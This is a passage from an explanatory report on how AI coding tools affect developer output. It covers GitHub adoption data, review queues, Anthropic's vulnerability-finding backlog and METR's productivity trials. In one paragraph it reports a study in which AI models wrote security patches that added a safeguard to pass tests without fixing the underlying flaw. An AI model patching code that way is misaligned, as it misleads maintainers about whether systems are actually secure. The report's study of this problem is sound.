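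In the lower layers, supervised agents have a much larger effect than the two non-AI tools. Demirer and colleagues point out that even if the whole Docker effect were bias, subtracting it would leave an 86% increase in commits. The same subtraction for releases leaves an increase of only 8%, which is not clearly different from zero.

Autocomplete does worse on this placebo test. Docker users had larger increases than autocomplete users in files, pull requests and releases, so the paper's claim that non-AI tools have "much smaller" effects at every layer doesn't hold for autocomplete. Docker is an imperfect placebo because it may itself make developers more productive, and some who adopted it in 2025 were probably also using AI. GitHub Pro is a cleaner comparison, but only 273 of its users had enough releases to count. Field experiments by a team that included Demirer and Musolff give better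 evidence for autocomplete's effect. They found a gain of about 26%, not far from the 36% here.

Activity across all of GitHub fits the agent results. Starting in early 2025, the monthly numbers of merged pull requests and new projects both rose above their earlier trends, pull requests by more. The number of new apps also rose in three of the four app stores the study covers, but total use of those apps did not grow.

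### Fitting the model to autocomplete

Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing by applying the CES formula with fixed inputs once at each layer. X is now the output of the layer below, and L, which stays the same, is the human effort the layer needs, such as reviewing, organising and deciding. The resulting Y becomes the X of the next layer.

They fitted the output elasticity θ and the elasticity of substitution σ to the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete acts on only one layer. Starting from the measured 3.28-fold rise in code, they applied the formula five times, with the same θ and σ each time, to predict the gains at the other five layers. They chose the values that minimised the sum of squared differences between the logarithms of the predicted and measured gains, which were θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25.

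The parameter θ determines how fast the gain shrinks overall, and σ determines where most of the loss happens. If σ were 1 and θ were 0.75, a 3.28-fold rise in code would lead to 144% more files, but the measured increase is 51%. A σ well below 1 produces this kind of pattern, with a very large loss at the first step and smaller losses afterwards.

With σ = 0.25, the exponent (σ−1)/σ equals −3, and the formula becomes simple to apply. If G is the factor by which a layer's output has risen, the quantity 1 − 1/G³ shrinks by a quarter at every layer:

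1. For a 3.28-fold rise in code, it starts at 1 − 1/3.28³ = 0.972.
2. After five layers it is 0.972 × 0.75⁵ = 0.231.
3. Releases therefore rise by a factor of (1 − 0.231)^(−1/3) = 1.091, or about 9%.

For an infinite rise in code, the quantity falls from 1 to 0.237, which gives about 9.5% more releases. The paper shows its predictions only as a chart, so those in the next table are a new calculation from its formula. The infinite case does not appear in the paper.

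| Layer | Measured gain | Predicted from 3.28 times the code | Predicted from infinite code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 50.8% | 54.5% | 58.7% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 19.2% | 20.0% |
| Projects | 13.6% | 13.0% | 13.5% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.5% |

If these parameters are right, autocomplete had already delivered almost everything that a tool confined to writing code could deliver.

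The result depends on the assumption that human effort at the later layers stays fixed. Demirer and colleagues call this "a significant simplification", since developers who spend less time typing can spend more on review or testing. With these parameters, code has a weight of 0.75⁵, or 24%, in the final release, close to O'Reilly's estimate that writing code is 20% of a developer's job. If coding also took up 24% of working time and developers could move the saved hours to wherever they were most useful, infinitely fast coding would raise releases by about 44% instead of 9.5%.

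The estimate of σ is also fragile. It relies heavily on the sharp drop between lines and files, which also appears for GitHub Pro (from 179% to 26%) and Docker (from 183% to 68%). Lines of code may vary more than the other measures, whatever tool people adopt. If we leave lines out and start from the 51% rise in files, a model with σ = 1 and θ = 0.65, which has no ceiling, fits the remaining four layers about as well as the published one.

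Others doubt the layers themselves. The blogger muratbuffalo objects that programming isn't a conveyor belt and that a single commit routinely changes fifty files. Demirer and colleagues describe their production function as "highly stylized" and present the fitted values as suggestive. The 9.5% is best read as an illustration of how quickly a gain can shrink as it passes through several layers of unchanged human work.

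### Why agents beat the prediction

Demirer and colleagues then used the same parameters to predict the gains from agents if they, too, only wrote code. For supervised agents, they predicted 58% more files, 32% more commits and 20% more pull requests, but the measured gains were more than three times as large. For autonomous agents, commits rose by 34%, close to the predicted 32%, but pull requests rose by 72%, compared with a predicted 20%.

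They attribute this to agents also acting directly on later layers. An autonomous agent opens the pull request itself, so that gain doesn't have to pass through files and commits first. In the model, a gain that enters at a later layer has fewer steps in which to shrink, so a modest improvement near the end can be worth more than a much larger one at the start.

Another calculation with the paper's formula supports this account. If we start from the 65% rise in pull requests under supervised agents and apply the formula to only the two remaining layers, it predicts a 21% rise in releases, close to the measured 20%. The prediction for projects is less accurate, at 34% compared with a measured 26%.

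The same formula gives a sense of how much could change as tools take on more of the chain:

| Last layer that AI makes unlimited | Most that releases can rise |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 9.5% |
| Pull requests | 32% |
| Projects | 59% |

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the gap between written and released software may narrow over time, as tools take over more of the later work or produce code that needs less review. Better models also seem to help, even within one generation of tools. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose tool ran on the same model throughout, had no such rise. This suggests the later gains came mostly from improved models and less from practice.

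muratbuffalo reads the trend less optimistically. Applying Amdahl's law to each generation in turn gives almost the same share of work sped up: 35%, 32% and 36%. If that is right, newer tools have made the same part of the job faster without reaching much more of it. The third figure is weak evidence, however, because it uses the 30% total for releases, to which autonomous agents contribute no separate estimate.

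Organisations can also shift people towards the slower steps. In Eastwood's article *AI boosts worker productivity*, from MIT's business school, Demirer advises making development teams smaller and putting more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software. The fixed-effort model leaves out this kind of change.

### Longer code, quality and private software

AI tends to write longer code, which could exaggerate the rise in lines and therefore the gap. Demirer and colleagues accept that this may affect lines and files, but reply that verbosity doesn't inflate counts of commits, pull requests or releases, and that the gains still shrink between those layers. They add that the objection doesn't apply to autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. That last point is weaker, since a developer can easily accept a suggestion longer than what they would have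 typed.

There is also little sign that developers are splitting the same work into more commits now that making one takes less effort, since the average number of lines per commit did not fall. It is harder to rule out that each release now contains more improvements. The study would count a release with twice as many improvements as before as one release, in which case the true gain in finished software would be larger than 20%.

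The study also does not measure quality directly, and its only evidence comes from app store ratings and downloads. Other research on the quality of AI-assisted code is mixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a later study that treats this one as its closest predecessor, cites work by He and colleagues in which an early gain in speed came with a lasting rise in code complexity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) lists other studies that found a trade-off between speed and quality, but also a controlled experiment in which code written with AI was no harder for later developers to maintain than code written without it. If quality has fallen, even the modest rise in releases overstates the benefit.

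Quartz, the business news site, notes that code written today may ship weeks or months later, so part of the gap could be a delay. The figures for weeks 21 to 30 come from people who adopted agents before about September 2025, and the data end in early 2026. The data can't show what happened to projects that take a year to release, or what more recent models have changed.

The data also cover only public projects, and most commercial software is private. Demirer and colleagues used GitHub's internal records for November 2025 to check how much the public data miss. The public data included only 24% of the people using autonomous agents, but 73% of the agent use by the people they did include was in public projects. The sample therefore gives a fairly full picture of the developers in it, but it leaves out almost everyone who works entirely inside companies.

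*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) fills much of this gap with data from 718 companies that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. It compares companies that adopted AI tools at different times between 2021 and 2026. After companies adopted agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. These effects are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because the averages include employees who did not use the tools. The increase is also only slightly smaller for pull requests than for lines of code, which suggests that the steep early losses on GitHub are not a general feature of software work.

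The later gap does appear in Chen and Stratton's data. They measured finished output by counting the tasks that each company marked as resolved, which happens once the code is running in the live product. They found no statistically significant increase in resolved tasks, and could rule out one larger than 12%. This is compatible with the GitHub model. With θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, a 23% rise in pull requests would produce about 11% more releases after two further layers, just under the 12% limit.

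If AI led companies to take on bigger tasks, a flat count of finished tasks would hide real growth. The GitHub study could not test for this, but Chen and Stratton had the data to do so. They used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time did not change after companies adopted AI.

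## Code review and security fixes: work that waits for people

Someone usually has to read and approve a pull request before it can be released. In the two-person team described earlier, work piled up because the programmer wrote twice as many features as the reviewer could check. But waits can become long well before reviewers run out of time.

### How a queue grows

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and 8 arrive. The changes come at irregular times and some take longer to read than others, so a new one often has to wait behind earlier ones. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for this case:

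average time = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

If reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and 8 arrive, a change spends an average of 1/(10 − 8), or half a working day, waiting and being reviewed. With 9.5 arrivals a day, the average rises to two days. Little's law multiplies this time by the arrival rate to give the average number of changes waiting or under review.

| Changes arriving per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to approval | Changes waiting or under review |
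|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

Speeding up one step can make the whole process take longer. Suppose AI cuts the time to write a change from a day to half a day, and the developers now submit 9.5 changes a day instead of 8. The team finishes 19% more changes, but the time from starting a change to getting it approved rises from 1.5 days to 2.5.

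Corrections have a similar effect. If 15% of reviews end with the change going back to its author and rejoining the queue, the reviewers can approve only 8.5 changes a day. With 8 new changes still arriving each day, each spends an average of two days with the reviewers instead of half a day.

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that the reviewers work through a single list in order. It applies only while arrivals stay below capacity, because otherwise the queue grows without limit. The two-day figure would fall to about one day if every review took the same time, and it would rise if AI agents submitted changes in bursts. Real reviewers also hurry when the list gets long. The numbers are therefore illustrative, but waits rise steeply near full capacity in almost any queue with irregular arrivals.

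A little extra capacity helps just as much. With 9.5 arrivals a day, raising the reviewers' capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the average time from two days to two-thirds of a day.

### Delivery speed and failures in software teams

Every year, DORA surveys software professionals about how quickly and reliably their teams deploy changes to the live product. In 2024, heavier use of AI was associated with lower throughput and more instability. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. DORA measures instability by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

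Teams might have kept changes moving by checking each one less carefully, which would explain both results. In Awan's study, though, reviews became less detailed even in projects without agents. The surveys can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because respondents report on their own teams and those who use more AI may differ in other ways. DORA's throughput score combines lead time with how often teams deploy and how fast they recover from failures, so it can rise even if each change waits longer for review.

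How much a team gains from AI may depend on how quickly it can test and release its work. The foreword to the 2025 report describes a trial at Adidas, where teams with quick feedback and loosely connected software gained 20% to 30% in commits, pull requests and feature delivery speed. Teams whose software depended closely on the company's business-planning systems gained little or nothing. This is the company's own account, but it fits the idea that slow steps after coding limit the benefit.

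DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the extra time developers spend reviewing AI-written code a "verification tax". They spend this time because they don't fully trust the code and there is more of it to review. DORA expects most organisations to go through a temporary dip in productivity while people learn the tools and while testing and approval catch up, but says nobody can predict how deep or long the dip will be.

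Companies that sell developer tools have more direct records of what teams do, but also a commercial interest in the conclusions. One of them, CircleCI, runs a service that automatically builds and tests code changes. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports on more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Since the first quarter of the year, the number of runs active on a typical day had risen by 40% on feature branches, where developers keep unfinished changes, but by only 17% on main branches, which hold the shared version.

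CircleCI suggests that teams may be starting more work without finishing it faster. But one change can trigger many runs, so some of the extra activity may be repeated testing of the same work. Broken builds do not seem to be the cause, because success rates on main branches had recovered from a five-year low and teams were fixing failures sooner. The busiest 5% of main branches went from 9.1 to 10.4 times as many runs as the typical one, so some teams are getting much more of their work through.

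Faros AI, which sells software that tracks engineering teams, reports in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* that developers using AI assistants merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, while company-wide delivery measures stayed flat. That works out to about 64% more pull requests per completed task, so part of the apparent loss may come from developers splitting tasks into smaller pieces or needing more attempts, rather than from work waiting in a queue.

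At Spotify, approval kept up as the number of code changes merged each month more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify then had to adapt its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to undo faulty changes. The number of merged changes does not measure how much the service improved for listeners.

### Finding security flaws faster than people can fix them

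Security work offers a clearer view of a queue, because Anthropic publishes counts for several stages between finding a flaw and fixing it. In April 2026 the company began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports flaws to their maintainers, the people who look after the code. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals on its public dashboard:

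| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The first queue forms before maintainers hear about the flaws. The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Anthropic also had not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws, because it and the firms lacked the capacity to do so.

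The second queue is at the maintainers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to a copy of the dashboard's totals on the security site Openwall (2026). Between then and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched only about three. The number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Because reports arrive so much faster than maintainers can patch the flaws, the queue keeps growing and the queueing formula no longer gives an average wait.

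Some of those 4,460 findings may be false alarms that need no patch, because some reports skipped the outside review. Many others are recent, and patches take time to write. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12% over the period, so maintainers sped up, but not nearly enough to keep up.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts far fewer fixes than the dashboard's 629. It found that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed another 4,866 as reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The dashboard includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while VulnCheck counted only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

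The choice of count matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) contrasts 11,813 new findings between early September and early November with only 15 new fixes. But an earlier VulnCheck post, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), put the dashboard's patch count at 421 in September. By that measure, maintainers had released about 208 more fixes, not 15. On either count, new findings still far outnumbered new fixes.

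Duplicates in the ledger also rose from two to about 1,670 over the same two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) attributes many of them to Anthropic reporting the same flaw more than once. If so, the maintainers' queue contained repeats as well as new work. VulnCheck takes the rise as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, and Garrity did find 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

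### Moving the queue to the maintainers

In October, Anthropic responded to its backlog by letting projects opt in to receive reports that no person had reviewed. The company says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports sooner but leaves maintainers to check them. In *OSS Scanner* (2026), Anthropic recommends the service for projects that already keep up with serious, verified reports, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed.

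Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck looked at the 34 that curl had made public and found that the project had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. Each rejected report still took some of a maintainer's time. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and asked people to post them publicly, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

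Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of findings as real, counting only the findings they reviewed. That rate may seem inconsistent with these results, but it includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. A single, heavily examined project is also a poor guide to the other 679. Still, the rate doesn't measure what share of reports will lead to a useful repair.

Maintainers with long queues also need to know which reports are urgent, and Claude's severity ratings were not much help. Garrity found that, among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high.

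Checking findings more carefully before reporting them may raise the share that maintainers fix. Cornelißen's own AI-assisted search service verifies every finding and includes evidence that maintainers can follow. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, about eight per project, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Anthropic averaged 7.5 reports per project, so a lighter load probably isn't the only reason for the service's higher fix rate. But the projects and flaws may have been easier, and the figures come from the service's operator. Careful checking also limits how many flaws the service can report.

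### Microsoft's repair capacity

Microsoft's experience shows that repair can speed up a great deal. The company released 570 fixes in July, 400 in August and 974 in September (Qualys, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review*, 2026). In October it released over 1,400, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026), and in November another 1,093. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the average a year earlier was around 100 a month and that Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the flaws.

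Unlike many open-source projects, Microsoft controls its own code, can move paid engineers to repairs, and can decide when to release the fixes. Other companies in Project Glasswing report similar changes. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic's ledger doesn't include repairs that such companies make to their own products, so the figures for open-source software understate the total number of fixes. Microsoft's counts don't show how many known flaws it has yet to fix.

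The extra fixes then become work for Microsoft's customers. Many companies test updates before installing them to make sure they don't break other software, and security experts told Krebs that the large batches were straining the teams that do this testing. Until a customer installs a patch, its computers remain exposed.

The number of patches is also a poor measure of how much safer people are. By October, the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used included only 26 Microsoft flaws from 2026, out of more than 4,000 that the company had fixed that year. A security researcher quoted by Krebs advised teams to install the fixes for those 26 first. If they do, a long queue of other updates leaves them less exposed than its length suggests, although attackers may later use flaws that are not yet in the catalogue.

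### Automated review and repair

AI can also do some of the reviewing. In the example with 9.5 changes a day, a tool that could safely approve a fifth of them by itself would leave 7.6 a day for people, and the average time for those would fall from two days to about 0.4 days. A tool that only added comments for the reviewer to read would help much less, and might slow the reviewer down.

In CircleCI's data, teams were running more checks in each automated run, and the runs still finished sooner. But the typical main branch had only about 1.7 runs a day, the same as in the previous quarter. This suggests that something other than automated testing, such as human review or deciding what to build, was holding back the typical team.

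Security fixes are harder to automate when a patch can pass its tests without solving the problem. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked two AI models to fix six serious, complex flaws under a range of conditions, including some that let the models revise their patches after automated checks. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved.

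Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the affected code, or added a safeguard that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. The six flaws were unusually difficult, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the success rate is a poor guide to how well current models handle routine repairs. But the study shows why passing automated tests isn't enough reason to approve a security patch. Mierczuk and colleagues recommend that engineers who know the code supervise the work.

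Some approvals also depend on what a project's owners want. A maintainer has to decide whether a reported behaviour is a flaw, given how the program is meant to run, and whether fixing it is worth the risk of breaking something for existing users. AI can gather evidence for these decisions and draft the patch, but in open-source projects the maintainers still decide what to release, and each company that uses the software decides when to install the update.

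## Measuring how much faster developers are: METR's trials and surveys

A forecast of finished output starts from an estimate of task speedup, which may itself be wrong. METR has tried to measure this speedup for software work with two randomised trials, a survey and an analysis of its own staff's use of AI. Its results range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold speedup, partly because the tools improved but largely because each method covers different tasks.

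### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers working on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

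Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. Although the developers misjudged AI's effect, they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest.

An error like this can reverse a forecast. Suppose coding takes half the time needed to finish a product. A forecaster who trusted the developers' estimate would use a task speedup of 1.25, and Amdahl's formula would give an overall speedup of 1.11. The measured task speedup of 0.84 gives an overall speedup of 0.91, so the product would take nearly 10% longer than without AI.

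Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues also think that the developers' deep knowledge of their projects limited how much AI could help, but they had too little data to say how much each cause contributed to the slowdown.

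Measured by lines of code, the developers would have appeared more productive with AI, although they took longer to do the work they had planned. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines relative to the time they had expected each task to take. Kwa later estimated from the same trial that they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task with AI.

The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might speed up even these developers. The 19% figure is now a historical result about early-2025 tools. The finding about developers' beliefs is still relevant because forecasters often have only people's own reports to rely on.

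### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider the results unreliable. The table gives the estimates that METR (2026) published for both trials, with each change in time converted into a speedup.

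| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Task speedup (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025: 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025: 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Neither of the later estimates is clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, mainly because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Among the developers it surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

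Leaving out even one such task can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, plus one that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. If the developer submits only the nine, the measured saving will be 5%. Across all ten tasks, the time falls from 38 hours to 19.1, a saving of about 50%.

The first trial had this problem too, to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The tasks behind the 19% slowdown may therefore not include some of AI's best uses.

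The second trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the published data to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers might change the measured time saving. AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. TFD estimated an overall cut of about 20%, assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled these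 better cases.

TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, but no calculation can account for tasks that nobody recorded. A 20% cut in time is a 1.25x speedup. For the true speedup to be 2x or 3x, the missing tasks would have to be very different from the recorded ones, as the 20-hour task was.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

The 20-hour task also raises the question of whether the developer would have done it at all without AI. If so, AI saved 18 hours. If not, it saved no time, and the benefit is whatever the result is worth, less the two hours spent on it. METR therefore distinguishes three measures of what AI adds to a person's work, which it calls uplift:

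- Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer a typical day's tasks from before AI would take without it than with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks a person chooses once AI is available, including any they still do by hand.
- Uplift in value is the factor by which the worth of the person's total work rises.

If people know how much AI helps with each task and spend their time where it is worth most, then:

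uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR takes this ordering from the economic theory of price indices, which deals with how to measure a change in the cost of living when people respond to new prices by buying different things. Assume that doing twice as much of every task produces twice the value. The argument then has two steps:

1. Suppose AI would let someone finish their old tasks in half a day. They could do twice as much of the same work in a full day and produce twice the value. If they choose a different mix of tasks, it must be worth at least that much, so uplift in value is at least 2.
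2. Suppose their new tasks would take three days without AI. Before AI, they could have done a third of that work in a day, for a third of its value. They chose their old tasks instead, so those must have been worth at least a third of the new ones. Uplift in value is therefore at most 3.

The earlier example of METR's engineer, who splits the day equally between documents and pull requests, shows how much the measures can differ. In the second version of the example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, while a document still takes an hour. METR assumes that the value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests.

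| | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Day's work before AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Old tasks: hours without AI, then with it | 8, then 6 | 8, then 4.8 |
| New tasks: hours without AI, then with it | 12, then 8 | 24, then 8 |
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
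| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

A forecaster who knew only the uplift on new tasks would overstate the gain in value by 9 percentage points in the first version and by 76 points in the second.

The ordering can fail if people misjudge how much AI helps, as the developers in the first trial did. They may then spend more time on tasks where AI helps them little. People may also use AI on a task even though it slows them down for now, because they expect the practice to help later. METR notes that such behaviour could even make uplift on new tasks smaller than uplift on old ones.

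The developers in the trials chose their tasks knowing that AI existed, but also that they might have to do any of them by hand. METR thinks the resulting mix probably lies between old and new tasks, which makes the estimates harder to interpret.

### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it quick, and which adds much less value than you would expect from the time saved. Kwa's examples from METR's staff include building a tool to display how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check.

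METR's survey report gives an example of how much these tasks can inflate a reported speedup. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours of work. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours instead of 40, so the uplift on new tasks is 3.9. But if the website is only slightly more useful than four more hours of research, the week is worth only slightly more than it would have been without AI.

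Building the website can still be sensible. An hour spent on a Cadillac task is worthwhile if the result is worth at least as much as an hour of the person's other work. If AI makes the task 30 times faster, each hour it would have taken by hand need only be worth a thirtieth as much. But it is a mistake to treat all the saved hours as if they would have gone into ordinary work.

Work that people would not have done without AI seems to be common, although not all of it is trivial. METR cites an internal survey at Anthropic in which employees said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. In eight pull requests by one METR staff member, about 47% of the estimated manual time was for work the person would not have done without AI. METR raises a similar objection to economy-wide estimates that add up time savings from chatbot conversations.

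### The 2026 survey

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. Their median estimates of AI's effect were 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value. To measure value, METR asked questions such as how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI, or how many similar people without AI their team would need to replace them.

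METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

METR had expected gains in speed to exceed gains in value, because people take on more of the tasks that AI does quickly, and was surprised that the difference was not larger. It thinks the median answers could plausibly reflect the true gain in value, but gives several reasons why they may be too high.

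The 2025 trial gives the most direct evidence of how accurate such reports are. Its developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. The survey's estimate of 1.3 times for March 2025 is close to what those developers believed at the time, when AI was slowing them down. If people in 2026 overestimated by the same proportion, a reported doubling would mean a true gain of about a third. There is no particular reason to expect the error to have stayed the same, but the calculation shows how much an error of this size could change a forecast based on such reports.

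METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public examples of the work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

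The sample may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to complete a long survey about it.

### Estimates from records of AI use

METR's highest speedup estimates come from its own staff's work with AI. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven staff members produced in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work in each transcript without AI. METR compared these estimates with the time the staff actually spent and found speedups of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

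METR calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on the true gain. When it compared 34 of the AI's time estimates with human ones, most of the AI's were longer. The staff also specialise in this work, so they would probably have finished it sooner than the generic engineer assumed in the AI's estimates.

A speedup on AI-assisted tasks is also smaller when measured over a whole day. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours at four times the normal speed, then spends four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 2.5. If the researcher also split the day equally between coding and meetings before AI, the uplift on old tasks is 1.6, and METR's square-root formula gives an uplift in value of 2.

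The person with the highest speedup typically ran more than two agents at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. METR notes that its first trial, in which developers did tasks one at a time, may have missed gains from running agents in parallel. But the extra tasks people do this way may be less valuable.

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, used a similar method on the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code. It added up the estimated time that everything each person merged in a day would have taken by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of those days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the total as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

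The table lists the main errors in these methods and how each affects the estimate of a person's overall gain.

| Source of error | Likely effect on the estimate | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Developers hold back tasks they want to do with AI | Too low | Both trials |
| Keen AI users refuse to work without it | Too low | Late-2025 trial |
| Developers do one task at a time | Too low | Early-2025 trial |
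| Records leave out work done without AI | Too high | Transcripts |
| People do extra tasks of little value | Too high | Transcripts, survey question on speed |
| The AI judge overestimates manual time | Too high | Transcripts |
| People misjudge their own speed | Too high in 2025, uncertain since | Survey |
| AI changes the quality of the finished work | Either way | Late-2025 trial |

Each method has its own errors, so they don't cancel out. The late-2025 trial and the transcripts cover tools from roughly the same period, and METR regards the trial's estimate as a probable lower bound and the transcripts' estimate as a soft upper bound. Together they give a range from almost no speedup to 13 times. A forecaster who uses a number from either end needs to say which tasks it covers.

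### Comparing two AI models on a fixed task

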